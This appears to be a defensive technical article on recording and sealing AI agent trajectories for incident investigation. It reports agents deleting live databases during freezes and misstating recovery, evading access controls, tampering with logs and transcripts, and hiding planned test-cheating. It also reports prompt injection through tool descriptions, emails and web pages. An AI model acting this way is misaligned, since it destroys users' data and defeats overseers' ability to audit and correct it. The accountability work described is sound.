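# Flight recorders for autonomous AI agents: recording, sealing and exporting trajectories for incident analysis

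## What an agent flight recorder is and why accountability needs one

An agent flight recorder records what an AI agent received, what it did and what followed, and keeps that record in a form that investigators can trust after a failure. It is named after aircraft flight recorders. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) sets out a larger blueprint for groups of agents that belong to several organisations. The need is widely recognised. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), writing for the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, list auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

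### The agent loop

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model reads its context (its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps), chooses an action, calls a tool such as a database client or a web browser, and reads the result, which is added to the context for the next round. The model only produces text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the context, turns the proposed action into a real command and passes the result back. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and usually holds its logs.

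Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a page of a web application shows no customers.

1. The agent opens a configuration file and finds the address of a database.
2. It queries the customer table at that address. The query contains a mistake and returns no rows.
3. It reads the project's setup notes, which recommend a reset script for empty databases.
4. It runs the script, which deletes every table and creates fresh ones.
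5. It checks that the new tables exist and reports that the database now works.

An agent took a database address from a configuration file and ran a reset script on it. The address belonged to the live database, and the script deleted the customer records. Developers routinely run reset scripts on test databases. An investigator who had only the reset command would know what destroyed the data but not why the agent ran it. Each recorded step (a model call, a tool call, a human approval) is an event, and the ordered events from the first instruction to the last result form a trajectory.

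### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Something close to this happened to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He was building an application with the agent of Replit, an online coding platform, and posting about it daily. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the deletion to 18 July 2025. According to SaaStr's own account, the application used one database for both development and live data, the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty, and it had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

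When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already said rollback covered database changes. Neon, which supplied the underlying database technology, had also described restoring code and data together in this way before the incident. SaaStr's explanation is that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which fits just as well as the claim in much of the press that the agent lied.

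So the agent was right about the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed, but wrong about recovery. Published accounts also disagree about the recovery. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, The Register quotes him crediting the rollback function, and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, still describes "permanent data loss". The first two may describe the same event in different words. The third looks wrong, but a reader with only these accounts would have to choose between them based on the reputation of the source.

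### Why nobody can settle such a case afterwards without a record

Rerunning an agent on the same input often fails to reproduce its actions, because language models usually pick each next fragment of text by drawing from a probability distribution. PromptQL's *How to Build an Audit Trail for AI-Generated Answers*, a vendor's guide with modest authority, says this variation affects most hosted and tool-calling models. The differences compound when an agent works in a loop, since one different query early on changes what the model reads later. Where exact reproduction is out of reach, Sardianos and colleagues propose running the agent many times from recorded inputs, with recorded tool results in place of real ones, and reporting the range of outcomes. This is possible only if someone recorded those inputs and results. A rerun of Lemkin's session would also need the database as it stood before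 the deletion.

The agent may also have changed in the meantime. Ezell and colleagues cite a 25 April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, for reasons that were not obvious even to OpenAI. They also cite a May 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation), after which xAI's chatbot brought up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Replit's repairs also changed its agent, so anyone who tested it after they took effect was testing a different system. According to SaaStr, within 72 hours Masad had announced separate databases for development and live data, along with other safeguards, and the agent gained access to the documentation on rollback.

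Operators seldom publish enough to close this gap. Manifold Security, a vendor, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully disclosed the root cause. These figures measure what companies chose to publish, and some companies may hold much better records that outsiders cannot see.

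The remaining evidence is the agent's own explanation, which is the weakest. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin's question to the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed with what the question already stated, later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and scored the severity of its conduct at 95 out of 100. A model generates such sentences from the text it is given, which here included an angry accusation. Nothing in the exchange establishes that a state resembling panic caused the command. Sardianos and colleagues accordingly treat an agent's account of its reasoning as an artifact that itself needs explaining, and give it no causal weight.

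A second deletion shows how persuasive these confessions can be. In April 2026 a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes how the agent listed its safety rules afterwards and admitted to breaking every one. The founder, Jer Crane, found those rules consistent with Cursor's documented instructions, so that part of the confession had outside support. It still did not explain why the agent made the call. (The hosting company, Railway, eventually restored the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported.)

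Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the unit of harm is a sequence of actions, so the record has to preserve order and context even if the agent is perfectly repeatable and remembers its actions accurately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* likewise warns that permitted steps can combine into an outcome nobody intended. Earlier steps matter even in the PocketOS incident, where a single call did all the damage in about nine seconds. The AI Incident Database notes that the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, and used an access token with very broad permissions. Explaining how that task led to a deletion in production requires knowing what the agent did before the call.

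### Debugging logs and audit records

Most operators already log a great deal. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that common tools such as OpenTelemetry, LangSmith and Langfuse help a cooperative operator find faults. These tools are designed for a single party who writes, reads and may edit the log. This works well for debugging, because an engineer who wants to know why a query failed has no motive to deceive herself and can usually try again if a few entries are missing.

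An audit record has to convince a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a court, any of whom may suspect that the operator has edited the log. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad promised a postmortem after the deletion. Replit was the natural party to carry it out, and there is no reason to think it would have done so dishonestly, but it also ran the agent, held the logs and had a business to protect. An honest operator in that position cannot prove its honesty with an editable log, so operators themselves have a reason to want a better record.

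The two kinds of record also differ in content. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, observes that a team's logging can all be in order and still not show what the model saw, why it picked a tool or whose authority it acted under. Even a log labelled an audit log may lack this information. In Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026), a team that ran agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, reports that its audit log alone could not show who had done what, or why.

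Sardianos and colleagues take distrust further by assuming that the systems under investigation also produce the record. An agent may act knowing that somebody will later reconstruct its conduct, and part of the logging system may collude. This is more suspicion than is necessary for a coding assistant that misread an empty query. It seems less excessive after July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation got around controls on their internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

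### Three questions for an investigation

Investigators need to ask separately what happened, what caused it, and who is accountable for it. Sardianos and colleagues think current practice conflates these questions.

A good record can answer the first question almost directly. For the Replit incident, it would contain the command as the harness sent it, the database that received it, and the instructions in the model's context at that moment. It matters a great deal whether the freeze was still among those instructions, and Lemkin's memory of typing it cannot establish that.

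Reading the record is not enough to establish what caused an incident. In this case, the single database, the lack of any mechanism to enforce the freeze, the empty query results and the model's choice of command were all present at once. Separate databases would probably have limited the damage from the same command to test data, but a different model might also have used the single database for years without doing harm. To weigh these factors, an investigator has to start from the recorded events and ask what would have happened if each factor had been different.

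Responsibility for the harm depends on contracts, promises and law as well as on what happened. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it should never be possible. SaaStr wondered in print whether it was at fault for never imagining that the preview and development databases were the same. No log is enough to determine which of them was responsible. Sardianos and colleagues say that regulators and courts require an answer only to this question of responsibility. That seems a little strong, since a court that is wrong about the events is unlikely to assign responsibility correctly.

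### Hashes, signatures and the two acts of sealing

A recorder relies on two standard cryptographic tools to convince a distrustful reader. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. A hash function turns input of any length, from one command to a year of logs, into a value of fixed size. SHA-256, which Bindschaedler and colleagues use, returns 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing "staging" to "production" in a long file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. Someone who kept only the hash on Monday can therefore check on Friday whether the file has changed.

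A hash doesn't show who computed it, though, so anyone who alters a file can compute a new hash and present the two together. A digital signature ties the data to a key. The signer uses a secret private key to sign the data and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. The signature doesn't show that the data is true, and an operator can sign a false entry. The operator can also sign a second, rewritten history with the same key, which is why recorder designs also store hashes with someone outside the operator's control.

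Sealing a record means committing to its contents so that others can detect any later change. It happens in two stages. During the run, the recorder hashes each event as it arrives and links it to the one before, forming a hash chain. After a failure, the operator closes the record by stopping all writes and deletions and making a final seal over what the recorder has collected. The design of Sardianos and colleagues includes both stages, sealing the record as it grows while the agents work and freezing it when an examination opens.

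Neither act can replace the other. An operator who first seals the files the morning after a failure commits to whatever they contain by then, including any edits made overnight. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that once an intruder controls the agent's machine, the recorder can protect older entries but cannot guarantee that new ones are genuine. Sealing during the run exposes a deletion but does not restore the deleted contents. In the Replit case, documentation quoted by The Stack says a rollback reverts the "AI conversation context" along with the database. The rollback that rescued Lemkin's data could therefore have removed that context from the working environment, and it would have been lost unless a copy existed elsewhere. Operators should therefore close the record before they start a repair.

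Both acts protect integrity, which means that nobody has changed what is in the record. Completeness, which means that the record contains everything it should, is a separate property, since an event that never reached the recorder cannot be sealed. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

The term "trajectory chain" has no settled definition. Here it means a trajectory whose events are cryptographically linked in order, together with links to the trajectories of any agents to which the first agent delegated work. In the scheme of Bindschaedler and colleagues, an event in the second agent's log includes the hash of the event in the first agent's log that requested the work, and the scope of the authority granted with it. If the second agent belongs to another company and deletes that company's database, an investigator can follow the link back to the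 request and check whether it covered deletion.

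## Choosing what to record

An operator has to choose what to record before the first run, because nobody can add missing details after a failure. In September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues published a specific list of what to record. Their recorder writes an event with eight fields when an agent calls a tool, reaches an approval decision, delegates work or changes something in the outside world.

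### The eight fields

Intent is the action the model proposed, recorded as a tool name and its arguments. Execution is the command the harness actually sent, with its exact parameters. The two often match, but a tool wrapper (the code that turns the model's request into a real command) can fill in a default address or expand one request into several commands. An investigator needs the execution field to see what reached the database, and the intent field to tell whether the model asked for a deletion or the wrapper produced one from a harmless request.

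Effects are whatever changed as a result: a return value, a difference in stored data, a response from another system or an error. Without this field, nobody can establish whether the command did any damage, or how much. Bindschaedler and colleagues want the field to record the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it. The Replit agent's false statement about recovery supports that rule. Filling the field takes some work, because a reset script may print only "done", leaving the number of lost rows unknown unless somebody built the tool to count them first.

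The policy field records each guardrail (an automatic check on proposed actions) that examined the action, its result, and the version of the policy in force. Investigators need this field to tell whether a check gave the wrong answer and needs a better rule, or never ran and needs to be connected to the tool.

Human approval covers who approved the action, when, and what the approval prompt said. The wording of the prompt matters because a developer who clicked "yes" under "Run the setup script?" did not knowingly approve the deletion of a live database, and a record of only the click would suggest that she did. In production, the approval should also carry a signature or token that ties the approver to that specific action. Otherwise, anyone who controls the harness could have forged the approval.

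The last three fields concern origins. Context provenance lists the documents and earlier tool results that the agent had consumed, with a hash of each, and identifies the environment as development, staging or production. This can help investigators find where the agent got the database address, or the idea of resetting anything, but it shows only what the agent had read, not whether the material influenced it. Code provenance consists of hashes of the agent software, the tool wrappers and any add-on packages. Without these hashes, investigators can't tell whether they are examining the software that failed. Delegation provenance links back to any agent that requested the action. Without it, investigators can trace the action only to the agent that carried it out.

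Separate fields also make the record easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs, then compared text searches of plain logs with searches on structured fields. The text searches returned 79 matches for guardrail checks and 13 for the delegation behind the harmful action, but only one match in each set was relevant. The structured searches returned only the right events. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and they compared their schema with plain logs, so this is weak evidence about how much time a real investigator would save over a mature audit product.

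### One event from the deleted database

The table below shows the fourth tool call from the earlier example, which ran the reset script. The names and values are fictional. The first row is the short event record, and the other eight rows are the payload, which the recorder stores separately.

| Part of the event | Content |
|---|---|
| Event record | Event `ev-0004`, sequence number 4, 3 March 2026 at 14:07:32.418 UTC; tool `run_script`; recorder `rec-2`; payload hash `9c41…e07b`; hash of event 3 `52fa…118d` |
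| Intent | `run_script`, with the argument `scripts/reset_db.sh` |
| Policy evaluation | Rule `destructive-command-check`, policy version 14. Verdict: allow, because the target environment is "development" |
| Human approval | None. Policy version 14 requires approval only in production |
| Execution | `bash scripts/reset_db.sh --host db-7.example.internal --database shop`, under the database account `shop_admin` |
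| Effects | Exit code 0; output "5 tables dropped, 5 tables created"; table `customers` had 8,311 rows before and 0 after |
| Context provenance | `config/app.env` (hash `b7d0…`); result of event 2, 0 rows (hash `e3b0…`); `docs/setup.md` (hash `41ac…`). Environment according to the configuration file: development. Environment according to the database server: production |
| Code provenance | Agent build `77e2…`; wrapper for `run_script` `0d9f…`; reset script `c518…` |
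| Delegation provenance | None. A developer started the run directly |

This one event narrows the inquiry. A guardrail examined the command and allowed it because the configuration file had the wrong label, which is also why nobody received an approval prompt. The model proposed the script and the wrapper supplied the address, so the investigator would want to look at both.

Bindschaedler and colleagues ask for the identity of the environment but don't specify where the recorder should get it. In the example, a recorder that copied the label from the configuration file would have repeated the mistake that caused the deletion, and the event would have been recorded as an ordinary reset in development. The table therefore also includes an entry from the server. Two of the rows contain "None" because an investigator couldn't tell whether an empty field meant that no approval took place or that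 the recorder failed to capture it.

The event still leaves out the system prompt and the conversation, because the schema has no place for them. If the developer had announced a code freeze an hour earlier, none of the eight fields would show whether that instruction was still in the model's context.

### What a replay needs

To rerun the agent from the same point, an investigator needs everything that went into the model and a description of what came out. Sardianos and colleagues call their set of replay inputs a determinism capsule, which contains the model version, the sampling settings and every tool response. Ezell and colleagues add the model's complete inputs and the runtime environment.

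The recorder should store the exact model version, not just the product name, because a provider can change the model behind the name. It should store both the version the harness requested and the version the provider reported in its reply. Even this may not be enough. Sardianos and colleagues point out that closed models can change without notice, in which case replay may not produce a valid estimate. They recommend making no causal claim in such cases rather than a meaningless one.

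Sampling settings control how the model picks each fragment of text. The temperature determines how often it departs from the most likely option, and the seed is the number that starts the random draws. Some providers don't expose a seed, which is one reason to repeat a replay many times.

The record should include the full text of the system prompt and the tool definitions. A tool definition tells the model what a tool does and how to call it, and the model reads it like any other text. Ezell and colleagues describe innocuous-looking tools whose descriptions contain hidden instructions, for example to send a user's data to an attacker. A hash would show that a definition had changed, but an investigator would need the text to see that the new version told the agent to leak data.

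When the harness shortens a tool result, the recorder needs to keep both the full and the shortened versions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the harness does not show it every error message in the terminal. An investigator would need the full output to learn that the error existed, and the shortened version to see that the agent was never shown it. Replay should use the shortened version, since that is what the model read.

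Many agents also keep notes, usually called memory, between sessions. If an agent reads a malicious web page on Monday and saves a sentence from it, that sentence may steer a run on Friday in which the agent reads no malicious page. The recorder therefore has to log each write to memory and its source, as well as each read.

Every action needs a timestamp so that investigators can match it against other logs, such as the database server's. Timestamps are less reliable for ordering events, because an agent may issue several tool calls at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event a number from a counter that only goes up, and an optional tag for calls that ran in parallel. The tag stops a reader from assuming that event 12 led to event 13 when the agent started both before seeing either result.

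Failed calls belong in the record too. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that usually looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice whenever the order system rejects its request for exceeding a usage limit. If the record included only successful calls, the agent would appear to have skipped the lookup.

### How three other proposals compare

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues considered the possible causes of an incident and asked what information an investigator would need to test each one. They identified activity logs, system documentation, and information about tools. The activity logs cover more than the eight fields because they include the inputs and outputs of every harness component as well as the model's own. If a filter was supposed to remove malicious text from a web page, an investigator can check its log to see whether the text got through.

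Much of an agent's system documentation is outside what a recorder can capture during a run, including the training methods and the change logs that list what the developer altered in each new version of the model or harness. A recorder can only store the version number that leads to the right document, and somebody has to keep the document. The same applies to some tool information, such as the state of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it, or whether a user had agreed to data collection in an earlier browser session.

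The paper also proposes that operators publish an incident report containing the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and a redacted log. They would keep the complete log and give it to investigators on request. This division makes the proposal more practical, because an operator can agree to keep a customer's messages without agreeing to publish them.

The Singapore guidance on agent risks, which lists auditability among its ten principles, is broader and less exact. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A recorder can store a rejected plan if the model wrote it down, but it cannot directly observe the causal influence of retrieved information on a decision.

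*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a record format down to the field names. Every record must have twelve fields, including the agent's identity and version, the action's type and outcome, and a hash of the previous record. The model's identity is optional. For privacy, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs and uses hashes instead, so an operator who wants the content has to store it in a separate system.

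For the deleted database, a record in Sharif's format would show that the agent called `run_script` and would contain a hash of the parameters. If the operator had kept no separate copy, an investigator could check guesses at the command by hashing them, but she could not read the command itself. The record would not show which database the agent had reset, even though it conformed fully to the format.

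Sharif's most useful addition is a field that shows whether the recorder wrote an entry before, during or after the action. A log written afterwards cannot prove that a check took place beforehand. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, Sharif therefore requires an entry before any action that changes outside data, and expects a second one with the result. The first entry would also survive if the reset script crashed the machine running the agent.

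The table compares the three detailed schemas on the points that matter most to an investigation.

| Item | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact command or parameters | Yes | Yes | Hash only |
| Full input to the model | Hashes of sources the agent consumed | Yes | Optional hash |
| Exact model version | No separate item | Yes | Optional |
| Sampling settings | No | Yes | Recommended once, among the session's operating parameters |
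| Tool results | Yes | Yes | Hash only |
| Human approval | Yes, with the prompt shown | No separate item | Optional entry when a person overrides the agent |
| Chain of thought | Excluded | Yes | Optional hash |

Sharif's draft has no official standing. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lists it as an individual submission outside its publication streams. The latest revision is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless he replaces it.

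Wider work at the IETF is at an even earlier stage. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, proposed a meeting in May to prepare a working group on auditing agents, and said a data model for the records still had to be created from scratch. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but a session under the same name took place at its San Francisco meeting in November, as Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026). The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and gave most of the time to architecture, use cases and the scope of a possible charter.

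Kühlewind uses "intent" to mean what the user wanted, whereas the flight recorder's intent field contains what the model proposed. In the example, the user wanted to see customers on a web page and the model proposed a reset script. Anyone who merges records from two systems should check which meaning each one uses.

### Whether to record the chain of thought

A model often writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before it acts. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this text out of the record, arguing that it varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may prohibit logging it.

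The contract is decisive wherever such a clause applies. The other two reasons are less convincing. Text that varies from one run to the next can't be regenerated later, which seems a reason to save it. Privacy is a real concern, but the flight recorder could encrypt reasoning as it does tool results, which can contain customer data that is just as private.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the case for keeping an agent's reasoning text. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. In their case study, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. An action log would look the same in both cases, but the reasoning text might have pointed to one of these explanations.

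Sardianos and colleagues include the reasoning text in their graph of the incident but don't treat it as a cause. Arrows in the graph represent influence, such as a message that led to a tool call, and no arrow leads from the reasoning to the action. An investigator can use the text to form a hypothesis but has to test that hypothesis in some other way. This looks like the best of the available positions, since it separates the decision to store the text from the decision to believe it.

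How far to trust the text is partly an empirical question. It can reveal what an agent is about to do. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which an OpenAI agent planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping unit tests and wrote this plan in its chain of thought. But the same study found that strong training pressure on the text, such as penalising a model for reasoning about cheating, can teach the model to hide the behaviour. Sardianos and colleagues cite a similar warning from Korbak and colleagues (2025), who described the opportunity to monitor chains of thought as fragile, and a finding by Turpin and colleagues (2023) that the reasons a model writes down don't always match what determined its answer.

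A chain of thought that never mentions cheating is reassuring only if the developer did not train the model to avoid mentioning it. Whether the developer did so is in the training documentation, so an investigator who receives the recorded chain of thought should also ask for the training history of that model version. Even with both, the research gives her no error rate for the particular passage she is reading.

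Suppose the agent in the database example had written "the customer table is empty, so this must be a test database" just before it ran the script. This would suggest that the mistaken query caused the deletion, and an investigator could test that hypothesis by replaying the run with a corrected query. If the agent stopped proposing the reset, the result would support the hypothesis without relying on the agent's own words. The test would be worth running even if the agent's reasoning had not mentioned the query.

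The chain of thought may also be needed for replay, whether or not it accurately reflects how the model reached its decisions. Many harnesses pass earlier reasoning back to the model in the next round, so a recorder that omits it is missing some of the inputs to later steps.

If the provider does not show the operator the model's reasoning, the operator can record that it was withheld, along with any summary provided instead, clearly labelled as a summary. If the provider returns the reasoning in encrypted form for use in the next call, the recorder can store that block too, because a replay may need it. The operator can still see the actions the model proposed, including those a guardrail blocked. A series of blocked attempts to reach the same database may be more informative than a paragraph of reasoning.

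The provider's identifier for each call is also worth storing, because it may be the only way to find the original text. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the corresponding logs. The identifier no longer helps once the provider deletes its copy. According to Ezell and colleagues, in August 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of both companies had agreements under which the provider stored nothing. Sharif's optional hash of the reasoning would help only if the provider computed it and kept the text, since an operator can't hash text it never received.

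### Volume, secrets and personal data

The short event records take up little storage. If an operator handles 1,000 runs a day, and each run has 50 steps with one model call and one tool call per step, there are 100,000 events a day. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, that is about 51 MB a day. However, they measured small synthetic events, and in real use most of the volume is in the payloads.

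The opening context (system prompt, tool definitions and task) might take 40 KB, and each step might add 10 KB of model output and tool results. A recorder that saves each piece once would then store 40 + 50 × 10 = 540 KB for a 50-step run, or 540 MB a day for 1,000 runs.

A simpler recorder might save the model's whole input at every call. This takes far more space because each input repeats everything that came before it. For a run of n steps with an opening context of size c and growth of g per step, the total is nc + gn(n − 1)/2. With the same numbers, this is 14,250 KB per run, or about 14 GB a day, which is about 26 times as much. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so long runs take up a disproportionate share of the space.

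The more compact method preserves the same information as long as the recorder stores an ordered list of the hashes of the pieces in each model call's input. It has to write a new list for every call because a harness may drop or summarise old material when the context fills up. In this workload the lists add up to 80 MB a day, which brings the total to just under 0.7 GB a day, or roughly 120 GB over six months. A company that can afford 1,000 agent runs a day can store that much without serious difficulty. But if the agents worked in a browser and the recorder saved a 500 KB screenshot at each step, the screenshots alone would take 25 GB a day.

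Secrets are a harder problem than volume. In the database example, the agent opened a configuration file to find an address, and such files often contain passwords too. If the recorder saves a password with the rest of the file, everyone who can read the record can log in to the live database. Before writing anything, the recorder should replace each password or access token with the credential's name, owner and permissions. An investigator rarely needs the password itself, but she does need to know that the account could delete every table. Ezell and colleagues likewise ask operators to retain how an agent obtained its access. Replacing a secret alters the recorded command, so the entry should mark where this happened.

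Personal data is harder to avoid, because it is often what the agent was working on. An agent that looks up a customer's order gets the customer's name and address in the tool result. The flight recorder encrypts this data and leaves only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name, unencrypted. Sharif's format relies on hashes alone, which protect a long document well but a phone number poorly, since anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Sharif seems aware of this, because he tells operators to identify records that contain personal data "even in hashed form". Mixing a secret key into the hash would prevent this guessing.

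The record exposes the people who work with agents as well as the people in the database. An approval field contains an employee's name and the time she clicked, and over a few months these entries show how carefully she reads what she approves. Flanagan raises the related question of what identifying an agent reveals about the person it acts for.

Saving full payloads only for dangerous actions, such as deletions and payments, would cut all these costs but could lose the steps that explain an incident. In the database example, the steps that explain the deletion were opening a configuration file, running a query that returned nothing and reading some setup notes. No filter would have marked any of them as dangerous at the time. It is safer to record every step in full and delete the payloads of uneventful runs after a fixed period. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period of this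 kind, with longer storage for agents that handle money or work in other settings where incidents are more likely or more serious.

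## Placing the recorder outside the agent's reach

The component that writes an event record can also leave events out, so an operator has to decide where to put the recorder as well as what to record. In the database example, the reset could leave traces in five places: the agent's own notes, the harness, a gateway between the agent and its tools, the operating system or network, and the model provider's servers.

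| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own notes | The model's account of its work | Anything the model omitted or got wrong | The agent, with its ordinary file tools |
| Harness | Model calls, tool calls, approvals | Events the harness drops; what a script does once it starts | The operator, and the agent if it can write to the harness's files |
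| Gateway in front of tools | Every request routed through it, and the reply | The model's context; tools the agent can reach another way | Whoever administers the gateway |
| Operating system or network | Processes, file access and connections | The reason for an action; effects on other machines | Anyone who controls the operating system or the monitoring equipment |
| Model provider | The model's inputs and outputs | Whether the harness carried out a proposed action, and what it changed | The provider |

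### What each capture point adds

The agent's notes are the easiest record to obtain and the least protected. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that an agent's tools can modify the files that hold its transcript. In tests of three command-line agents, two rewrote their transcripts in bypass mode. All three accepted a forged entry as a message from the user when they resumed a session, so such an entry can mislead the agent's next run as well as an investigator. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs.

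The harness handles every model call and tool call, so its record is usually much fuller, but often nobody else can check it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Language models did the examining, although a model from a second vendor reached the same conclusion.

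A harness can lose events without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted it for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this or one other kind left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs. An investigator would see an orderly file in which the model proposed only one call at a time. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Nothing inside a record showed whether it was sound.

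A dedicated recorder can have similar problems if it runs alongside the agent's code. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a working open-source recorder that hooks into the agent's process. The agent's program can write to the directory that holds its record, so the recorder treats that directory as untrusted after the run. Verification fails if the recorder has found certain kinds of planted file there.

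A gateway is a separate program that receives each tool request, passes it on, and records both the request and the reply. In *Mandato* (2026), agents connect to the gateway as if it were the tool server, and the real tool servers accept connections only from the gateway. An agent can't bypass the gateway to reach those servers, so the log's coverage depends on the network's design rather than the agent's cooperation.

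This works only for tools behind the gateway. An agent with a built-in shell can run arbitrary commands and may not need those tools. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lists three remedies, from weakest to strongest: scan the agent's configuration for built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's, put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keep all passwords at the gateway. If the passwords in the database example had been kept at the gateway, the configuration file would have contained only a placeholder, and a script that connected directly to the live database could not have logged in.

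Monitoring the operating system captures what programs do even if the harness never logs it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It records processes, files and connections, and reads the agent's traffic with its model where that traffic is unencrypted on the machine. It then links the model's replies to later actions by ancestry (which process started which), timing and matching text. In one test, a project's documentation led a coding agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. The monitor captured the whole sequence as 521 events and merged them into 37. Some of the links between replies and actions are inferences, because two events can occur in the same fraction of a second without one causing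 the other.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks an agent's influence through files. If an agent writes a script and an unrelated process reads it an hour later, the monitor connects the two. In a controlled test, it reconstructed such a chain that was absent from the application's own trace. It doesn't try to recover the model's intent, and it assumes that no attacker controls the kernel. In the database example, such monitoring would show the script starting but not the loss of 8,311 customer rows, because that happened on another machine.

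The model provider's copy is valuable because the operator can't change it. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log of the traffic byte for byte. The copy covers only what passed between the harness and the model, and providers may delete it within weeks.

### Why a perfectly sealed log can be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and contains three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Verifying the log again would not show which of these happened.

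A check that reads only the log can't distinguish between two histories that produce the same log. In one history, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In the other, it also sent *c* without approval, and *c* never reached the log. The check must give the same answer for both, but "every email had approval" is true only of the first. Sealing the log or storing its hash with an outside party can't help, because both cover only the entries in the log.

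A claim like the firm's is therefore much easier to disprove than to support. A single email at the gateway disproves it if the agent sent the email and a complete list of approvals has no match. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email. Zhao proves this for a model in which the independent record is accurate and the audited party may omit actions but never invents them.

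Dai and colleagues tested the difference between integrity and completeness by making a harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a model reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain still passed verification in all 28. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that logged model traffic, processes and file changes. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record exposed all 28 falsifications, because anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record had been fabricated or rewritten.

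The researchers then finalized their comparison rules before applying them to 84 new runs that used another vendor's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for added or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 clean records, while the check for omissions flagged 15, all because SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls. A model that knew the rules found one gap in them, which the researchers closed with a one-line repair. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days.

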